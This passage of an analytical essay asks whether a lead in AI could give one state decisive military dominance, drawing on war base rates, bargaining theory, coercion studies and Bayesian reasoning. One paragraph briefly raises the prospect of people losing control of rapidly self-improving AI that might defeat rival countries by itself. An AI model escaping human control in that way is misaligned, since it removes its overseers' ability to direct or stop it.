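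The case for much higher speeds relies on feedback. Forethought's researchers describe AI that improves its own software, designs better chips and helps to build more of them. Software would improve fastest because it needs no new factories. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought guessed in 2025 that the software feedback loop had only about a 20 per cent chance of fitting more than ten years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 60 per cent chance of fitting in more than three. A shorter burst could be faster, but these estimates come from people who take the possibility of explosive progress very seriously.

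Whether feedback keeps speeding up progress depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than discoveries get harder. Suppose each doubling in the quality of AI software takes 80 per cent as long as the one before. Progress would then take about 20 doublings, an almost millionfold improvement in quality, to become 80 times as fast. If each doubling took half as long as the last, six or seven would be enough. Nobody knows how many doublings are possible.

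Under Cotra's assumptions, making AI progress ten times faster would take about 200 to 360 times as much research labour if software normally accounts for half to two thirds of that progress. A hundredfold speed-up would take more than 20,000 times as much, even before allowing for easy discoveries running out. Millions of copies of an AI researcher might supply that labour, but they and their experiments would need chips to run on.

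The philosopher David Thorstad, a prominent sceptic, argues that good ideas become harder to find and that one slow step can hold up everything else, much as the time it takes to move forces limits what a bombing campaign gains from faster targeting. A reader commenting on a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, applies the point about slow steps to coding. If coding is only half of a team's work, speeding it up can at most double the team's output. The usual reply is that AI will eventually do the other half too. That is a good reply for reading papers and planning experiments, but a weaker one when the slow step is physical, such as waiting to see whether a new material cracks after thousands of hours of use.

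A hundredfold speed-up in all technology therefore seems possible but unlikely, at least in the first months after AI takes over most research. A lead of decades would more plausibly come from a much longer gap combined with a speed-up of ten or fifteen times.

### From a design to an army

A new design has little military use until someone builds it in quantity and soldiers learn to use it. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe studied how electricity changed warfare, and concluded in 2023 that such general-purpose technologies affect armies widely but slowly, and partly through the civilian economy. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use this history to question whether any country could quickly turn better AI into military dominance. They also doubt that weapons could be produced very rapidly in the short term, because robotics has progressed comparatively slowly.

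Even a known design can take years to produce in large numbers. Ford began building its Willow Run factory in 1941 to make the B-24 bomber, which had first flown in 1939. Despite the full support of a government at war, the factory reached one bomber an hour only in 1944.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that states benefit from a major innovation only if they can afford it and can change how their forces work. The country that invents a weapon may therefore not be the one that gains most from it. Britain completed the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but by the Second World War Japan and the United States were using carriers more effectively.

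Such delays would slow the rival too, so they don't close a gap by themselves. Suppose two countries each need a year to build a factory that makes 1,000 drones a month, and one of them starts three months earlier. When the slower country's factory opens, the leader already has 3,000 drones. Three months later the leader has 6,000 against 3,000, and after a year its advantage is down to five to four. But a short lead would last much longer if factories helped to build more factories, as Aschenbrenner expects. If production on both sides doubled every month, the same three-month head start would always give the leader at least eight times as many drones as its rival.

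The delay gives the rival time to notice the factory, copy the design or attack before the drones are ready. The leader's advantage would be most lopsided in the first few months, when it had the fewest drones.

Cyberattacks avoid most of these delays, which is why Aschenbrenner expects a leader whose lead is only months to rely heavily on them. Cyber is also the field with the longer measured gap.

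### How rivals could close the gap

The quickest way to catch up with a better AI model is to steal it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale whose top level would stop a determined operation by a powerful state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that they could reach level four or five within a few months.

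Theft limits a lead however fast the leader's research becomes. If a rival steals the best model every six months, it is never more than six months behind in AI. If research runs ten times as fast as usual, that limits the technological lead to five years of normal progress. But the rival still needs chips to run the stolen model and skilled people to improve it. It would also have to steal the designs of any weapons the leader has developed with the model, or repeat the work.

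Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers, which is called "distillation". American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on this, and in 2026 the companies and US security agencies took steps to stop it. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese site Ifeng, She Zongming argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro disproves the accusation because it improved despite these defences.

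Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on one widely used index at its launch in October, against 58 for the best closed model. This is good evidence that Moonshot has skilled researchers of its own. It doesn't show how much they gained from distillation, since the defences against it may have let some answers through, and Moonshot could have collected useful ones before the defences were in place.

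Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the sabotage or missile strikes that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe could halt work at a data centre almost immediately. But they expect this to slow AI progress without stopping it permanently, because better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers train powerful models without huge data centres. Sabotage by hacking may also be difficult. They note that few cyberattacks have severely damaged a chosen target, even in wars between states with advanced cyber forces.

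A leader also depends on its allies. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines made only by one Dutch company. If other governments began to fear American domination, they could hold back supplies or share their own technology with one another. Taiwan would find this very hard, because it relies on American protection against China.

### How the leader could widen it

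When AI speeds up AI research, it widens a lead most if only the leader benefits. That hasn't clearly happened yet. If Anthropic had improved twice as fast for a year while everyone else kept to the old pace, its competitors would have fallen about six months further behind. Yet the best open-weight model was only three months behind in December 2026. The followers seem to have sped up too, whether through their own use of AI, distillation or hard work.

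Computing power could change this. Bogaart and colleagues report that the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 per cent, or about a seventh as much. They also find that the capacity added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a country with a seventh of the leader's chips is a little over two years behind in computing power. Chinese companies narrow this gap by renting chips abroad, but it is still much larger than the gap between the two countries' models.

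So far Chinese developers have made up for having fewer chips with good engineering and, perhaps, distillation. That could become harder when AI does most of the research, because the number of AI researchers a country can run will depend on its chips. If the gap in AI then grew towards the gap in computing power, a tenfold speed-up would be enough for a lead of about 20 years. Faster economic growth could add to the lead by paying for more chips.

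Secrecy would also help the leader. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company could go further and stop selling its best models, so that competitors could not distil them. But it would lose the revenue that pays for its chips, and would need a government or very patient investors to replace it.

### Can gradual progress still give a decisive advantage?

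Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it more plausible that a state needs a large lead in AI to overwhelm a rival than that a small one is enough. AI at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. Their main argument is that people wrongly imagine a finish line, a level at which AI beats anything weaker, even AI just one level below. They also cite an argument that each advance in AI takes more effort than the last, while copying an advance remains comparatively easy, so followers tend to stay close.

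Kokotajlo argued in a 2019 post, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, that gradual progress could still lead to such dominance if it became fast enough, because a lead of the same few months would then be a much larger lead in technology. In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's terms, a three-month gap might be one level today and fifteen later.

Kokotajlo's argument depends on leads staying about the same length in months as progress speeds up, and the limited evidence so far fits that. By Raschka's measure, major open-weight models were 71 days behind at release in 2024, 130 days behind in early 2025 and 64 to 175 days behind in late 2026, with no clear trend. If progress has sped up over those two years, a lag of the same length now represents a larger gap in technology. But a twofold speed-up is a very mild test of the argument. A rival would probably try much harder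 to steal or sabotage the leader's work if each month of delay put it years' worth of progress behind.

Under both positions, therefore, the outcome depends on how far the leader's technology is ahead of its rivals'. The positions differ over whether research could speed up enormously before rivals copied or stopped the leader.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have a further reply about an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI rapidly builds a better one. They argue that even if this produced a huge lead, it would make people more likely to lose control of the AI, and a state that can't control its AI has no decisive advantage. This is a serious objection for a government hoping to benefit from its lead, but the AI might still defeat the country's rivals.

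Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show how these doubts affect the case for racing. At first, a state that races alone gets a payoff of 4, while two states that both hold back get 3 each. Because a decisive advantage is uncertain, they lower the 4 to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only in the strict sense, because in their revised table racing still does as well as restraint if the other side holds back, and better, by 1 to 0, if the other side races. Doubts about the size of a lead therefore do not make restraint the better choice in this game on their own. To show that restraint is better, they rely on their other arguments, that racing provokes rivals to race and that states can use deterrence and agreements to hold one another back.

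## Which past cases should count, and how much?

No group of past cases gives a usable probability that an AI lead would bring world domination. Nobody has dominated the world, so any figure depends mostly on what we decide to count as an attempt. Past wars are better evidence on narrower questions, such as how long it takes to beat one state of similar strength. Past wars may understate what an overwhelming advantage could achieve, because states sure to lose sometimes give in without a fight. But such states give in less often than one might expect, especially when the stronger side wants to end their independence.

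### One war, several base rates

Suppose a state is about to attack a neighbour a third as strong, and we want to estimate its chance of winning from past wars. In the older Correlates of War list, initiators won 55 per cent of all wars but only 33 per cent of those since 1945. Initiators at least three times as strong as their targets won 62 per cent of their wars, 42 per cent of those since 1945, and 76 per cent of those in which no other state was involved. The planned attack belongs to the first four of these groups, and to the fifth if no other state joins in, so the estimate ranges from 33 to 76 per cent depending on which group we use.

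Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. They usually treat it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a group. *The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that it also affects the main rival theories, including versions of the view that probability is a person's degree of belief. Hájek thinks part of the problem disappears if we accept that every probability depends on how the event is described. The five percentages then don't conflict, because each is the answer to a different question. But he concedes that the practical problem remains. A government deciding whether to attack still has to know which figure to act on.

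Using the narrowest group that fits gives us more similar cases, but narrowing a group soon leaves no cases at all. The figure of 76 per cent is also no help to someone deciding before a war, because its group depends on whether other states join, which nobody knows in advance.

Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue in *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem of choosing a reference class for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for a single case. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions separately for young drivers, city drivers and young city drivers, but nobody can do that for a prediction about the first superintelligence, because there is only one case.

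### Base rates and analogies

Forecasters often call reasoning from a reference class of similar past cases the "outside view", and reasoning from the details of the case itself the "inside view". In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Kokotajlo complained that "outside view" had come to cover too many methods. He had heard people use it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, averaging several estimates and dismissing ideas that sound like science fiction. By his rough guess, only a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and the rest benefited from the good reputation that reference classes had earned. He asked people to drop the term and name the method they were using.

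One critic replied that misuse is a poor reason to abandon a useful term. Another reader thought the outside methods did have something in common, since they all look for patterns rather than mechanisms. Kokotajlo's advice still helps here, because arguments about AI leads mix methods of very different quality. The Correlates of War list is a proper reference class, since researchers set rules for inclusion and then looked for every case that qualified. The Gulf War and the conquistadors are analogies, which Kokotajlo describes as reference classes with lower standards. Analogies, including those in his own essay on Cortés and Pizarro, can show that something is possible but not how often it happens.

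### What if it has never happened?

Kokotajlo's post begins with someone else's argument that we have to rely on the outside view, which means predicting from similar past cases, because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly surpass people. Kokotajlo thought this was backwards, because past cases are most useful when there are plenty of them.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out what to expect when we start with no idea how often something happens, so that every rate from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. After a number of trials, the chance of success on the next one is:

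(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. If something has never happened in 10 trials, the rule puts its chance on the next trial at 1/12, or about 8 per cent. If it has never happened in 100 trials, the chance is about 1 per cent. To apply the rule to world domination, we have to decide what counts as a trial.

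| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Chance on the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| One state alone having enough of a new weapon to defeat everyone else | 0 | 50% |
| The American nuclear monopoly | 1 | 33% |
| Bids to rule a continent or more, such as Napoleon's | Say 10 | 8% |
| Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 95 | 1% |
| Coup attempts, 1950–2010 | 457 | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same history. The bottom two estimates are low only because we have padded the record with events that could never have led to world domination. We learn nothing about superintelligence, for example, from the 1969 war between El Salvador and Honduras. The top two estimates use so few real cases that they come almost entirely from the imaginary success. Being unable to think of a precedent is not a good reason to believe that world domination has a 50 per cent chance.

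Even if everyone agreed on ten trials, the estimate would be weak. Another common version of the rule adds half a success and half a failure, which lowers the estimate from 8 per cent to 4.5 per cent. If the true rate were 26 per cent, ten failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty.

If we count years instead of attempts, we don't have to decide what qualifies as an attempt. If nobody has dominated the world in 200 years, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 5 per cent that someone will in the next ten, and the answer is nearly the same if we count 20 decades. But this assumes that the next decade will be like the earlier ones, which people who expect AI to be decisive deny.

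Averaging the groups doesn't settle the matter either. Giving 90 per cent of the weight to the 95 wars and 10 per cent to the nuclear monopoly produces an average of about 4 per cent, but nearly four fifths of that comes from the monopoly, a single case. When the estimates differ this much, a small change in the weights affects the average more than all the data on wars do.

### Why lopsided disputes may not become wars

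Even a complete list of wars is a biased sample of disputes. Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because fighting is costly, there should normally be a deal that both sides prefer to war. In his example, two states are dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each side on average (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

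Let p be the probability that state A would win a war, and let a and b be the costs of war to A and its opponent, as shares of what is at stake. Both sides then prefer a peaceful settlement to war if it gives A a share between p − a and p + b.

Now suppose A has a 95 per cent chance of winning. War is worth $75 to A and minus $15 to B, so B would do better to hand over all $100 than to fight. A can get at least $75 without fighting, and the dispute never appears in a list of wars. But if B wrongly thinks it has a 60 per cent chance, it expects $40 from fighting and will accept no less. A still wants at least $75, so no division of $100 can satisfy both.

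A dispute that looks one-sided is more likely to end in war if the weaker state expects to do well, rightly or wrongly. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost sure they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved, but it could not convince the Russians of this without giving away its plans. Japan won, and a better-informed observer would not have considered the war one-sided.

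Disagreement about strength is only one cause of war in Fearon's theory. States may also fight because one misjudges how much the other cares about the dispute. *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999) builds on Fearon to argue that the outbreak of war is partly unpredictable. If governments allow for everything they can observe when they bargain, wars will start because of things they can't observe.

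An invented example shows how large this selection effect could be. Suppose overwhelmingly strong states make demands in 100 disputes. The weaker side gives in 80 times and fights 20 times, and the strong states win eight of those wars quickly. A list of the wars would show quick victories in 40 per cent of cases, although the strong states quickly got their way in 88 per cent of the disputes.

But leaving out wars that never happened can also make strong states look too successful. A government that expects a war to go badly usually doesn't start it. American leaders rejected an attack on the Soviet Union in 1950, for example, so that war is on no list. Whether the record understates the value of strength therefore depends on how often the weak give in without a fight.

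### How often do the weak give in?

The political scientist Todd Sechser compiled the set of 210 threats that he and Fuhrmann later used to study nuclear weapons. In *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser, 2011), he found that the target fully complied in 87 cases, or 41 per cent. That rate is higher than those in the later study, which did not count a threat as successful if the challenger had to use force.

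States that spent more on their armed forces than their targets won concessions in 36 per cent of 163 cases, while those that did not outspend their targets succeeded in 60 per cent of 47. The difference may arise because strong states demand more and weak states make threats only when they have an unusually good chance of success. Sechser warns that these simple comparisons are no substitute for a fuller analysis. Still, they do not support the idea that weaker states usually submit.

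His list includes only explicit demands, so it can't show how often states give in before anyone threatens them. Finland spent much of the Cold War avoiding policies that might anger the Soviet Union, and deference of that kind leaves no threat to record. A dominant AI power might gain a great deal from similar deference.

Haun, in *Coercion, Survival, and War*, examined 30 crises between 1950 and 2011 in which the United States used or threatened force against a much weaker state. The United States achieved its main aims in 20 of them, but threats alone failed in 13 of 19 cases. So the United States usually prevailed, but often only after using some force.

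Haun argues that weak states resist when a demand threatens the survival of the state or its rulers, because no punishment would be much worse than complying. On the eve of the ground war in 1991, Saddam Hussein agreed to leave Kuwait over 21 days. President Bush insisted on 48 hours, which would have forced the Iraqi army to abandon its heavy weapons and left Saddam exposed to revolt. Haun adds that Bush had worried Iraq might back down, because its army would then have survived to threaten its neighbours. Some threats recorded as failures may therefore be ones that the stronger side hoped the weaker side would reject.

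World domination is the largest possible demand, so on Haun's account it should meet the most resistance. He mentions rare exceptions from around the Second World War. In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded military bases in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and all three agreed. The following summer it occupied and annexed them with hardly any fighting. It also demanded territory from Finland, which refused, fought for three and a half months and lost about a tenth of its land, but stayed independent.

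The Correlates of War list includes only the Finnish war, so someone who judged Soviet power by that list would find one slow, partial victory and miss three complete ones. These cases are the best support for the view that war records understate what great strength can achieve.

However, they don't show that such victories spread easily. In March 1939 Germany took over what remained of the Czech lands after threatening to bomb Prague. This bloodless success made other states more willing to fight, and about two weeks later Britain promised to defend Poland.

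### Why a stronger threat can be harder to accept

Giving in makes sense only if the stronger side will then stop. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that power makes a state's threats more believable but its promises of restraint less so. They found both effects when they asked a representative sample of Americans to imagine a dispute with a more powerful or less powerful China. A history of restraint made China's assurances more credible. Survey respondents may not behave like a cabinet in a crisis, but leaders have had similar worries. Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear programme in 2003 after American assurances about his future, and in 2011 American aircraft joined the campaign that helped overthrow him.

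Sechser's related explanation in *Goliath's Curse* (2010) is that a weak state may fight a war it expects to lose in order to look like a difficult target in future. Fearon suggests that Finland and the Chechens may have fought for that reason. Cebul and his co-authors think the explanation can be simpler, because a state has nothing to gain by yielding to a first demand if it expects more demands whatever it does.

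A state with a superintelligence would struggle to make a believable promise to stop. But all these explanations assume that resistance can achieve something. Haun says that threatened states resist as long as they have the means, and the strongest claims about AI are that it would take those means away. Past threats are therefore better evidence about a large AI lead than about a total one.

A rival might also attack before the leader's advantage became overwhelming. Fearon shows that a declining state may attack because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Suppose a disputed prize is worth $1 billion this year, and each later year's benefit counts for a tenth less than the previous year's, so that keeping the prize for ever is worth $10 billion. The rival has an even chance of winning a war today, so fighting is worth $5 billion minus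 the cost of the war. Next year its chance will fall to 5 per cent. If it waits, it can get at most the whole prize this year and almost nothing afterwards, which is worth about $1 billion. Attacking now is better unless the war would cost the rival more than about $4 billion.

The leader could promise to share the prize later, but once it was stronger it would have no reason to keep its word. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a LessWrong post, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before any state develops it. Such a war would be between fairly equal powers, so the usual record of wars would be a better guide to it than encounters between the very strong and the very weak. If both sides had nuclear weapons, though, attacking could bring the attacker far more harm than the prize was worth.

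### How to adjust a base rate

A base rate is only a starting point, and evidence about AI should be able to change it. The standard method is Bayes's rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10 per cent is the same as odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose we find evidence with a likelihood ratio of 5 for the claim that an AI lead could be decisive. Odds of 1 to 9 become 5 to 9, which raises a probability of 10 per cent to 36 per cent. The same evidence raises 1 per cent to only about 5 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that the choice of reference class still matters after fairly strong evidence.

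Evidence with a ratio of five would have to be about the later steps between an AI lead and domination. Examples would be robot factories that double their output every month, or realistic exercises in which AI found every missile submarine even when the crews tried new ways to hide. The ratio would be five if we thought such a result had a 50 per cent chance in a world where a lead could be decisive and a 10 per cent chance in a world where it couldn't.

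Most of the evidence so far is weaker. Believers in a decisive lead would expect METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, by its estimate, but many sceptics could accept it too. If the chance of seeing that estimate were 90 per cent if a lead would be decisive and 60 per cent if it would not, the ratio would be 1.5, which would raise a 10 per cent probability of a decisive lead to about 14 per cent. The war with Iran is probably only slight evidence against a decisive lead, with a ratio a little below one, because few people on either side of the debate claimed that faster targeting alone could defeat a country.

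It is easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings with likelihood ratios of five would have a combined ratio of 25 and raise a probability of 10 per cent to 74 per cent. But better test scores, faster research and rising sales partly reflect the same improvement in AI models, so multiplying their ratios would raise the estimate too far. Choosing the conquistadors as the reference class because AI will be so powerful, and then raising the estimate for the same reason, also counts the evidence twice.

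### Does AI's record of surprises change the odds?

People who rely on past trends have recently done badly at predicting AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September.

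Forecasts for research mathematics were even further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a famous open problem until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd also judges that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in AI 2027, the scenario Kokotajlo helped to write, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. So some of the people who take a decisive AI lead most seriously have predicted AI progress better than their critics.

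Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in one survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, at 40 per cent against an actual 40.7, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. The Cybench error matters more for military purposes, because cyberattacks are the quickest way to turn an AI lead into an attack.

These errors are a good reason to expect more capable AI sooner, but a weaker reason to expect quick victory, because wars have often lasted longer than forecast. American officials expected the Iranian operation to take four to six weeks, and the conflict was still unresolved nine months later. Todd also notes that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or the size of the economy by now. Those effects depend on how quickly people and organisations adopt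 AI, as do many military effects.

Skill at one kind of forecast may not carry over to another. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to learn how well the systems do on unusual ones. People who predicted test scores well have not shown that they can predict whether a nuclear state would surrender, and diplomats who understand surrender may know little about AI.

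One way to use both kinds of knowledge is to estimate separately the chance that AI becomes extremely capable and the chance that a lead in such AI would be decisive. Suppose someone puts the first at 20 per cent and the second at 5 per cent, which gives 1 per cent overall. If they raise the first figure to 60 per cent after reading Todd's review, the overall chance rises to 3 per cent. If they also came to expect AI that could find hidden missiles or mass-produce an army of robots, they would have to raise the second figure too, and the overall chance would rise much further.
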